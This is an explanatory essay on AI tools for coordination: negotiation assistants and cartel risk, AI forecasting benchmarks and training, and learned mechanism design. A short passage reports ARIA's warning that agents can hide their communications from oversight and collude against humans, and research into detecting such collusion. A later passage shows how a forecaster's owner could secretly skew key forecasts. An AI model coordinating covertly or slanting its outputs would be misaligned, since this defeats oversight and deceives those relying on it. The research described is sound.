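The river assistant looks for agreements that benefit everyone in a negotiation, and a cartel wants the same kind of agreement. Suppose five construction firms use the assistant to decide who will win each of a city's contracts. Each firm gains £2 million, and the city pays £15 million more for the same roads. The assistant has created £10 million of value if we count only its users, but there is a net loss of £5 million once we include the city.

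Small groups already notice and pursue their common interests more easily than the general public does, so a tool that makes secret agreements easier could help a few officials plan a coup before anyone can organise against them. Forethought also worries that automated agreements will replace social ties that reward people for behaving well.

Tools for making binding commitments also carry a risk of extortion. Suppose an upstream district threatens to cut the river's flow unless the others pay it £5 million. Cutting the flow would cost the others £20 million, but it would also cost the upstream district £3 million, so the others may doubt the threat and refuse to pay. If the upstream district hands control of the sluices to software that will carry out the threat automatically, the others have good reason to pay. Other districts then have a reason to make their own threats first, and if two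 incompatible threats are both automatic, everyone suffers. Forethought warns of such a race in its 2025 paper, and adds that commitment tools could lock in choices that people later regret.

ARIA warns that teaching agents cryptography may help them, or malicious people, "collude and cartelise against humans". Yet its list of things AI agents can do better than people or ordinary software includes making credible commitments and hiding the true nature of their communications from oversight. One of the Cooperative AI Foundation's new fellows will study how agents coordinate covertly, and another will use decoy agents to look for collusion.

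### Forethought's case for "defence-favoured" tools

Because of these dangers, Forethought calls the tools in its 2026 *Sketches* "defence-favoured". It describes six, roughly from most to least feasible today. The easiest is a facilitator that interviews 3 to 300 people separately and drafts a decision most of them can accept. The next three are negotiation assistants, cheap AI arbitrators, and a matchmaking service that finds people who would benefit from working together. The fifth would let an oversight body compare an institution's public claims with its internal records. Forethought gives the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. The hardest is an AI auditor that checks one party's confidential records and tells the other party only whether the first has kept its promises.

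Forethought argues for building such tools despite the risks because they could prevent wars, help AI developers agree to be cautious, and help the rest of society organise against cartels and coups. It says some uses look good under almost any assumptions, such as transparent facilitation and widely available charter tech. It also argues that somebody will build coordination tools anyway, so careful people should start early and influence their design.

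That last argument supports improving the tools more than it supports speeding them up. If a negotiation assistant will arrive in 2029 anyway, a program can still do some good by making it harder for cartels to use. Bringing the assistant forward to 2028 would also give cartels an extra year with it.

The tools that most need funding may not be the ones that look safest. Forethought expects businesses to pay for facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and matchmaking. It thinks confidential auditing and institutional oversight need more help from philanthropists and governments, because they require large upfront investments and their benefits are widely shared. But confidentiality is the feature most useful to a cartel. Forethought says it isn't yet confident which parts of the field are best and hasn't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else.

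### A test for protective tools

A program could test each tool on harmful tasks as well as useful ones. Some teams would try to divide a river's water, while others would try to fix prices without a regulator noticing. Suppose an AI assistant raises the success rate from 50% to 70% on water-sharing and from 20% to 60% on price-fixing. It would fail the test because it helps more with the harmful task. If a second version reports every agreement to a regulator, and success rates become 68% on water-sharing and 25% on price-fixing, it would keep nearly all of the benefit and remove most of the harm.

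The graders would have to count gains and losses to people outside the negotiations, since a cartel's victims have no part in its talks. They would also have to decide how much each outcome matters, which no exercise can determine. A tool that helps settle a thousand water disputes could still do more harm than good if it also helps with one coup.

A test that required agreements to be made public would separate many treaties from most cartels, because publication usually ends a price-fixing deal but not a treaty. But it would also reject some valuable tools, such as those for dissidents under a dictatorship, who need to organise in secret, and for diplomats, who often explore a peace deal before either side can admit to talking.

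Others may modify a tool even after it passes. Except in special cases, ARIA requires the teams it funds to release their software under licences that let anyone modify it. This lets every district inspect the assistant, but it also lets the construction firms delete the part that reports to the regulator. To prevent this, the developers could keep that part on a server that all users must go through. But whoever ran the server would then have power over everyone's negotiations, and Buterin wants protective technology to avoid that kind of central authority.

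## Forecasting: the domain with a clear score

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected forecasts precise enough to check, and his later tournaments identified superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Rival governments can disagree just as badly. If one expects a dangerous AI system in two years and the other in twenty, they will struggle to agree on what to do about it.

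Forecasting seems more like protein folding than the other domains where people hope for coordination tools. Old news contains many thousands of events with known outcomes, future events provide a blind test, and a computer can score a forecast instantly.

### Why an honest forecast scores best

The usual score is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. Someone who gives a ceasefire a 0.7 chance of lasting the month scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it lasts and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. If the true chance is 0.7, the average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 would score 0.01 if the ceasefire lasts and 0.81 if it fails, for a worse average of 0.25.

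In general, if the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the average cost is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, so a forecaster does best by reporting exactly what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and many natural-looking scores lack it. Suppose the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring. If the true chance were 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 only 0.30, so a model trained on that score would learn to exaggerate.

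The second part, *q*(1 − *q*), depends only on the event. Even a forecaster who correctly gives a ceasefire a 0.7 chance has an expected score of 0.21, so a score means little without another forecaster's score on the same questions to compare it with.

For questions with several possible answers, researchers add up the squared errors for each answer. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and someone who divides the probability evenly among four answers always scores 0.75.

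### Training on old news

News from after a language model's training text ends can supply forecasting questions whose answers are already known but absent from that text. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained OpenForecaster on such questions by fine-tuning Qwen3, a fairly small, open general model with 8 billion parameters.

Earlier projects had mostly taken their questions from prediction markets. People write those questions by hand, so there are too few of them. Most also have yes-or-no answers, so a model that reasons badly will still get about half of them right, and training will then reinforce the bad reasoning. To get questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025, Chandak and colleagues had one language model draft questions from news articles and another check them.

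| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Draft three questions from each of 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Discard those that the article doesn't clearly answer, or that aren't about the future | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove leaked answers | 150,500 |
| Drop questions with numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Keep only events from 2024 onwards | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the questions chosen in the third step leaked the answer in their own text, although the instructions forbade it. The checking model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a simple text search caught the rest. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecasting model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question instead of working it out. Training on the same number of questions with the leaks removed improved it, and training on only 10,000 questions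 that had passed every filter improved it more.

The model also needs recent news, which can leak information from after the forecast date too. Search engines show articles that editors have since updated, and their rankings reflect what later turned out to matter. Chandak and colleagues therefore used an archive of monthly snapshots and gave the model only articles published at least a month before the answer was known. Five short extracts raised accuracy by 9 to 18%, depending on the model.

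They trained it by reinforcement learning, and the two obvious rewards both failed. Rewarding only correct answers made the model badly overconfident. Rewarding only a version of the Brier score led it to answer "Unknown" to about 40% of questions, because guessing on hard questions gained it almost nothing. Suppose the best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0, while guessing with 10% confidence scores 0.19 if right and -0.01 if wrong, an average of only 0.01. Adding a full point for every correct answer raises that average to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still scores best by stating its confidence accurately. With this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy rose.

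On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, drawn from different newspapers, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than an open OpenAI model about fifteen times its size. Its confidence also became more accurate on general knowledge and science tests, which is relevant to spillover. But news coverage favors unusual events and sometimes appears late, so some of the apparent foresight may be about events that had already happened. The team also left out long written forecasts because nobody knows how to grade them.

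### Finding evidence and judging it

OpenForecaster learned to judge evidence that a separate program had selected. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger general model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for evidence as well as judge it. Their system, AlphaBet, writes its own search queries, reads articles, does calculations and gives a probability for each outcome.

The model practised on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, forecasting each one at several dates. Suppose the event is a central bank's decision in December. The model forecasts it in October using only what was published by then, and again in November and early December, and all three forecasts are scored against the actual decision. This produced 3,965 exercises, which aren't independent cases but still helped. On test events from March to May 2026, training at one date per event cut the Brier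 score from 0.731 to 0.668, and training at several dates cut it to 0.626. The extra gain from using several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's loss into two gaps. Suppose all the news published so far justifies an 80% chance that a ceasefire will hold, but the model finds only articles that justify 65%, and then reports 50%. The information gap is the difference between 80% and 65%, and the reporting gap is the difference between 65% and 50%. Averaged over many questions, the losses from the two gaps add up to the forecaster's total loss compared with the best possible forecast from the news available at the time.

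To see which gap had shrunk, they gave the same readers the articles the model had found before training and those it found after. The later articles improved every reader's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model did better than the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from judging evidence better. The trained model was ahead by 0.035 even with no articles, which suggests that part of what it had learned was how confident to be.

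A model trained on a proper score can still learn to give the wrong probabilities if the training method distorts that score. The method here makes several attempts at each question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The standard version then divides each attempt's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose the correct forecast is 80% and the attempts cluster around it. If the event happens, their scores are close together, and dividing by the small spread makes the update larger. If it doesn't happen, the spread is about four times as large, and the division makes the update smaller. The model therefore learns too much from the outcomes it expected, and by the formula Ye and colleagues derive, training would push its forecast towards about 94%. They left out the division. In their comparison runs, keeping it made forecasts overconfident while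 hardly changing how often the most likely answer was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

A score of 0.626 is better than the 0.771 that would come from dividing the probability evenly among the answers, which requires no knowledge. The untrained model's 0.731 was barely better than that. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model with the same search tools but no special forecasting training, scored 0.624. All of these systems did worse than Polymarket's traders, who on a geometric average gave the outcome that occurred about one and a half times as much probability as AlphaBet did.

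### AI systems against people

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It draws its questions from data series, such as share prices and counts of violent events, and from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was a scaffold from the company Cassi AI, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. Its *p*-value against the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The *p*-value was about 0.15 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

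A high *p*-value means only that the test found no clear difference; there may still be one. A more serious caveat, which the Forecasting Research Institute itself raises, is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It therefore uses a statistical adjustment to compare today's systems with people who answered different questions two years earlier, and that adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

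Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, also objects to the questions. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the "market" questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Sports statistics help a lot in answering that, whereas clients ask about new political situations with little data.

Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price and can copy it. According to Good Judgment, an earlier model's forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the market's. *The copier line*, a statistical analysis of the benchmark, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore match superforecasters on these questions just by copying the price. This would matter a great deal to two governments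 in a confidential negotiation, because there would be no market price for the system to copy.

At least one system adds information that the market price lacks. Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, describes a forecaster built by the investment firm Bridgewater. On its own, it does worse than busy markets, but combining its forecast with the market price beats the price alone, which would be impossible if it were only copying the market.

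The comparison may also put the models at an unfair disadvantage. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objects that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Individual errors partly cancel in a median, so the typical superforecaster is probably less accurate than the benchmark's human score suggests.

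Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the outdated baseline by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in more than nine contests out of ten (*p* = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. For the spring contest, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a plausible range from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

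The choice of bots matters. A team of all 274 summer entries lost to the professionals by about 12 points. Four of the ten professionals also finished above every bot. A government that bought an ordinary forecasting bot in 2026 would not have gotten the accuracy of a superforecaster.

The Metaculus Cup is open to everyone. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published that July. Metaculus users then gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points to the top human's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and compares such results to exhibition matches. Ranks are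 hard to interpret because entrants choose how many questions to answer. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130, but according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered most of the questions. By November, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, counted the Cup among the contests in which AI equals or beats top human forecasters.

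Whether AI will forecast much better than people depends on how much of the remaining error can be removed. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already near the limit. They think nearly all of the best forecasters' expected penalty is the *q*(1 − *q*) term in the formula above. In reply, Alexander points to weather forecasting, where six-month forecasts are still hopeless but six-day forecasts have become much better since 1990. A limit exists, but nobody knows whether today's best forecasts are close to it. Alexander expects the next two years of results to settle this.

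### What would happen if they signed?

De Neufville says decision-makers find it hard to use a single probability, and also want to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so. For two governments considering an agreement, the most useful forecasts would be conditional. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance of a secret violation within two years if both states agree to cap the size of training runs, and the chance of a dangerous system if they don't agree.

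Companies already sell conditional forecasts, but the evidence is discouraging. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters, but expected gradual improvement.

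Conditional forecasts also provide much less data, because a forecast can't be scored unless its condition comes true. A developer who asks a system to forecast the results of 1,000 proposed treaties, each with a 2% chance of being signed, can expect to score about 20 of the forecasts. Errors in the rest won't affect the system's record.

Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead a negotiator. Suppose relations between two countries are equally likely to be warm or cold. When they are warm, the countries sign a treaty 80% of the time and have a 10% chance of conflict. When they are cold, they sign 20% of the time and have a 40% chance of conflict. The treaty has no effect, but the chance of conflict is 16% if they sign and 34% if they don't, because they are more likely to sign when relations are already warm. A negotiator who sees only those two forecasts could wrongly conclude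 that signing would roughly halve the risk.

One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts with warm and with cold relations. The forecasts would then correctly show that the treaty makes no difference in either case. Real situations have many such factors, and just ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations. Alexander notes that forecasting every combination would be a crazy amount of work for people, but only a somewhat larger bill for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters, such as a secret reason why one side wants the treaty.

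The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused. Forecasting otherwise lacks a simulator like this. These tests should show whether a system can tell cause from coincidence at all, though a system that passes in a game with fixed rules might still fail at forecasting the effects of real governments' decisions.

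### Rare and distant events

Coordination matters most for disasters, which are rare, and the Brier score does little to separate better forecasts of rare events from worse ones. Suppose one forecaster gives a war a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the war happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, where lower is better, so the first forecaster scores only slightly better despite giving the war ten times the probability. Developers can instead use a logarithmic score, which is also proper and penalizes the second forecaster much more heavily, at 6.9 compared with 4.6 for the first.

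No scoring method can make up for having too few cases, however. If 100 unrelated crises each have a 1% chance of leading to war, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. If the true chance were 2.2% each, there would still be an 11% chance of no wars. A record of no wars would therefore only modestly favor the 1% estimate over the 2.2% estimate, and collecting 100 comparable crises would take decades.

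Forecasts of distant events have a similar problem. Alexander used an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch to estimate the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It processed 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and gave 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake, and the forecasts can't be checked for 14 years.

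Until then, developers can check whether a system contradicts itself. A forecaster that gives a treaty a 30% chance of being signed by 2027 shouldn't give it 20% by 2028, since the later deadline includes the earlier one. On questions about events up to 2028, Chandak and colleagues found that their training reduced such contradictions by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. Earlier work links consistency to accuracy, but a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for instance by giving every treaty a 1% chance by every date.

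Forecasters have had trouble predicting the progress of AI itself, though any agreement about AI would depend on it. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. One such miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem with the forecasts.

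### When people believe the forecast

A proper score rewards honest forecasts only if they don't affect the outcome. OpenForecaster and AlphaBet learned from past events, which their forecasts couldn't affect. A coordination tool is meant to change what people do, so its forecasts may affect the outcomes used to score them.

The two AI developers would each slow down if they trusted the other to, so a public forecast of what they will do could be self-fulfilling, like a prediction that a bank will collapse. If a forecaster they both trust gives each a 90% chance of slowing down, both will. If the forecaster gives each a 10% chance, both will race. Either forecast would get a Brier score of 0.01, so training a system only for accuracy gives it no incentive to make the first one.

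Somebody would have to choose between the two forecasts on other grounds, which would make the forecaster more like a mediator. A more modest solution, though again a conditional forecast, is to publish both: "if each of you expects the other to slow down, both probably will; if not, both probably won't." The developers can then see that their problem is one of trust and look for a way to check on each other.

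### Would rivals share a forecaster?

Alexander thinks people may accept a precise figure such as 11% more readily from a machine than from a person, and may be less likely to suspect the machine of political bias. But Alexander is also pessimistic, because people already have well-informed AI systems on their phones and still repeat claims they could quickly disprove by asking one.

Rival states have better reasons for suspicion. Suppose a company in one country runs a forecaster with an excellent public record on 5,000 questions, and its government secretly has the company shift the forecasts on the five that matter most by 20 percentage points. Each altered forecast adds an average of 0.04 to the Brier score for that question. This raises the average score across all 5,000 questions by 0.00004, far too little for anyone to notice. A good record is evidence of skill, but very weak evidence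 of honesty on the questions where a rival would most want to cheat.

A neutral owner would remove some of the danger, but either state could still plant false news in the system's sources. A forecaster that uses only public sources will also lack each government's secret information, which is often the most important evidence about what that government will do.

Each side may find it easier to use its own forecaster and compare the answers. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, already publishes a similar comparison. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets the probabilities and reasoning of three companies' systems beside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. If one government's system gave a secret weapons test a 5% chance and the other's gave it 40%, officials could trace the difference to a particular satellite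 image or assumption, even if they still disagreed.

### A 1% chance of a treaty

Alexander also asked the two companies' systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. These estimates were unwelcome because Alexander's own movement was putting a lot of money and effort into securing such a treaty. Alexander decided that the question was unlike those the systems are good at, and noted that AI experts have sometimes predicted AI's course better than superforecasters. But Alexander also admits that it looks bad to reject the systems' forecasts the first time they seriously conflict with one's own view.

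There are good reasons to treat the two figures as rough. No such treaty has ever existed, so the systems have no close precedents to base a forecast on. Both figures are low, but systems of this kind are usually built on similar general models and use much the same news, so they may share errors. Yet one figure is more than twice the other, which would matter to anyone deciding how much to spend. The outcome also depends on a few leaders, who may change their minds when the technology changes.

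None of this shows that the true chance is high. A treaty between rivals over a valuable technology would be unusual, and the forecasts are at least a reason to be wary of plans that depend on one.

The wording also matters because a "yes" requires several things at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the two countries have a 20% chance of agreeing to slow down AI, that such an agreement has a 25% chance of including strict checks, and that strict checks have a 20% chance of being cryptographic. The chance of all three is then 1%. A treaty enforced by human inspectors would count as a "no", even though it might work. If better tools raised the chance that strict checks are cryptographic from 20% to 60%, the total would rise to 3%. A funder would need the separate figures to decide where to work.

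A low total also doesn't mean the work is a waste of money. A program that raises the chance of a treaty from 1% to 2% adds one percentage point, the same as one that raises it from 50% to 51%. A funder needs estimates of the chance with and without the program, and neither system was asked for those.

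## Learning rules for auctions, shared resources and group agreement

Mechanism design is the task of writing terms that all parties will want to keep, such as those of a treaty between two states. The main difficulty is that the parties have private information. A government selling radio frequencies, for example, doesn't know what each phone company would pay, and asking the companies gives them a reason to lie. Economists call a set of rules incentive compatible if every participant does best by telling the truth.

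### Two bidders and one item

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. For example, a bidder who values the item at 0.6 and bids honestly gains 0.2 if the other bid is 0.4, and no other winning bid would lower the price. If the other bid is 0.8, the bidder could win only by bidding above 0.8, and would then lose 0.2. Nobody gains by lying, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do.

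Now suppose there are two bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller receives the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. The seller can do better by setting a reserve price of 1/2, below which the item stays unsold:

| Bidders' values | Chance | Average price | Contribution to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | unsold | 0 |
| One above 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
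| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The total is 5/12, a quarter more than before. A seller who offers the item to one such bidder at a price *p* sells with probability 1 − *p* and so earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest when *p* is 1/2. The economist Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no incentive-compatible auction earns more in this case. Myerson's general method, which Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) explain in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, replaces each bidder's value *v* with a "virtual valuation":

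v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

Here *F*(*v*) is the chance that the bidder's value is below *v*, and *f*(*v*) is the probability density at *v*. In the example, the virtual valuation is 2*v* − 1. The seller gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual valuation and keeps it if they are all negative, which in the example happens when both bidders' values are below 1/2.

The reserve price helps only the seller. Because the item sometimes goes unsold, the average value the auction creates falls from 8/12 to 7/12, and the bidders' part falls from 4/12 to 2/12. An auction that maximises revenue is therefore a poor model for a treaty, which should benefit everyone who signs it.

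### Training a network to run an auction

Myerson's solution covers only one item, and nobody has found the best auction in general even for two bidders and two items. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) therefore trained a neural network, RegretNet, to find good auctions.

RegretNet takes each bidder's bid for each item as input. One part of the network outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item, with some probability left over for not selling it. Another part outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the expected value of their items, calculated from their bids. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than that expected value.

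Training maximizes average revenue from simulated bidders with randomly drawn values. If this were the only objective, the network would learn to charge people everything they bid, and real bidders would respond by bidding less. Training therefore also penalizes regret, the most a bidder could have gained by lying while the other bids stayed the same. A program estimates regret by starting from a false bid and adjusting it step by step to increase the bidder's gain. The penalty grows during training as long as profitable lies remain.

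After training on 640,000 simulated sets of values, RegretNet earned an average of 0.878 with two bidders and two items, compared with 0.862 for the best earlier method. Its measured regret, the amount a bidder could gain by lying, was below 0.001. It also handled five bidders and ten items, far beyond what economists could solve by hand. In one case with a known solution, it earned 0.554, more than the 0.550 earned by the best incentive-compatible auction, but only because bidders could still gain slightly by lying.

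Dütting and colleagues proved that, with enough training examples, revenue and regret will be about the same for new bidders from the same distribution as they were in training. But real bidders may come from a different distribution. Regret is also an average, so a regret of 0.001 could mean that one bidder in 500 can gain 0.5 by lying. And the program that looks for lies may miss the most profitable ones.

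A later network, RegretFormer, had this last problem. Its developers tested one starting lie in each case, while RegretNet's developers had tested 1,000. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used a better search, which found the best lie about each item separately and started from those. With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer's regret was 0.366 under this search, instead of the reported 0.005. RegretFormer's revenue of 6.18, which had looked much better than RegretNet's 5.54, assumed honest bids. RegretNet's regret was 0.0016 in both tests.

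### Exact guarantees and readable rules

Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that no profitable lie exists. They study auctions of one item in which the bidders' values are related, as when several oil companies bid for the same field. Such an auction is incentive compatible if a winner who raises their bid still wins, and if the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. The network is small enough for a mathematical solver to check this for every possible set of bids. If the solver finds an exception, the developers can train the network on it or raise the winner's price until the exception disappears.

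This method's revenue averaged within 0.26% of an upper limit with two bidders and within 0.87% with five. The same team also made a version of RegretNet exactly incentive compatible, meaning that bidders could not gain by lying. It fell short of the limit by 2.7% with two bidders and 2.8% with five. The best traditional auctions fell short by 2.4% with five bidders, so at least in this setting, the modified RegretNet had no advantage over them.

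Exact guarantees are harder to get with many items. *BundleFlow* (2025) provides them for a single bidder by learning a menu of bundles and prices that doesn't depend on the bid. The bidder receives whichever entry is best for them according to their bid, so lying can't get them a better one. Extending this to several bidders still takes too much computation.

A state is unlikely to accept rules that consist of thousands of numbers inside a neural network. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, had language models write the rules as short programs. Separate code first corrects any rule that rewards lying, though the correction usually lowers revenue. A simulation then scores each program, and the model tries to improve on earlier ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo started from a program that always returned zero and reached Myerson's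 formula after about 200 rounds.

Newer models wrote the formula in one or two attempts, but their explanations cited Myerson, so they had probably remembered it. Their success is therefore weaker evidence that they could solve a new problem. GPT-4o had to search for the formula too once the researchers deleted the sentence telling it that it was an expert in mechanism design.

Researchers now use similar searches for public decisions. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) applies the method to votes in which residents decide how to spend public money. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) tests hospital policies in a simulation where providers change their behaviour in their own interest. Designers of such rules must also decide what counts as a good result, which is harder than measuring revenue.

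### A rule that people vote for

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses votes as its measure. In its game, four players receive coins each round and choose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among them. If the rule divides it equally, each coin contributed returns only 0.4 coins to the player who contributed it, so each does best by contributing nothing, even though all four would gain if everyone contributed. One player gets ten coins a round, and the other three get between two and ten each.

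Training with live players would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained neural networks to imitate people, using about 4,000 records of earlier play. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win these virtual players' votes. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under another, and voted on which rule to use when they played again for money.

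| Alternative to the AI's rule | Voters | Share preferring the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 776 | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times their contribution | 740 | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their own coins that players contribute | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

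The AI's rule resembled its closest rival, the third in the table, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Its modest lead over that rival disappeared in the most unequal games, where the AI's rule got 47.4% of the vote. The human referees had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they won. They tended to give too little credit to poorer players who contributed a large share of their coins.

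The participants were online workers in Britain and the United States, playing for at most £8. They didn't know that an AI had designed the rule, so the votes don't show whether people would accept a rule they knew came from an AI. Koster and colleagues also warn that a system trained to win majority votes may neglect minorities.

### Keeping a common pool full

In that game, players started each round with the same number of coins regardless of earlier rounds. Fisheries and forests don't recover so easily, so *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) uses a pool that can run out. A social planner, the party that sets the rules for everyone else, hands out units from a pool of up to 200. Each of four players keeps some and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. If they keep too much, the pool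 empties and the game ends.

The researchers again trained an AI planner on virtual players, but this time to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game. They tested it on 160 groups of four people, with 40 groups under each rule. When the planner offered everyone equal amounts, only 5% of the pools lasted all 40 rounds. When it made offers in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60% lasted, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, so could never recover. Under a mixture of the two rules, 30% of the pools lasted.

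Under the AI planner, 65% of the pools lasted, and all four players were still active in just over half of those. Players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule. Inequality was lower too, with a Gini coefficient (where 0 is perfect equality) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The planner allocated resources generously when the pool was full and more strictly when it was low. When players returned too little, it usually excluded them for one to five rounds, then made them a larger offer to bring them back.

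The researchers turned this behaviour into a simple rule. A fraction *w* of each offer is an equal share, and the rest depends on how much the player last returned:

w = (pool / 200)²²

With a full pool of 200, everyone gets the same. At 190, about a third of the offer is split equally, and at 180 only a tenth is. In a second experiment, this rule did about as well as the AI planner and produced less inequality. Players later earned more in total under a retrained planner, but they found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. Some of that preference may have been for the explanation they were given, because they had read how the simple rule worked but only what the AI planner's goal was.

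The team also tested whether the benefits would fade as people learned how the planner behaved. Groups played three games in a row, and their earnings rose from the first to the third under the retrained planner but fell under the proportional rule. This is encouraging, but a fishing fleet would have years to find loopholes, much longer than three games. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks, where each participant has a local pool and exchanges resources only with some of the others.

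### The Habermas Machine

For some groups, agreeing on a statement matters more than dividing money. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) presents a language model built for this purpose, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes down an opinion. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and chooses one that should have broad support. The members then criticise it, and the system writes a new version.

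The study involved 5,734 participants. Small groups in Britain discussed divisive subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. They endorsed the AI's statements more strongly than those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views also moved closer together after the AI's mediation. This didn't happen in groups that only shared their opinions, so learning what the others thought can't alone explain the change.

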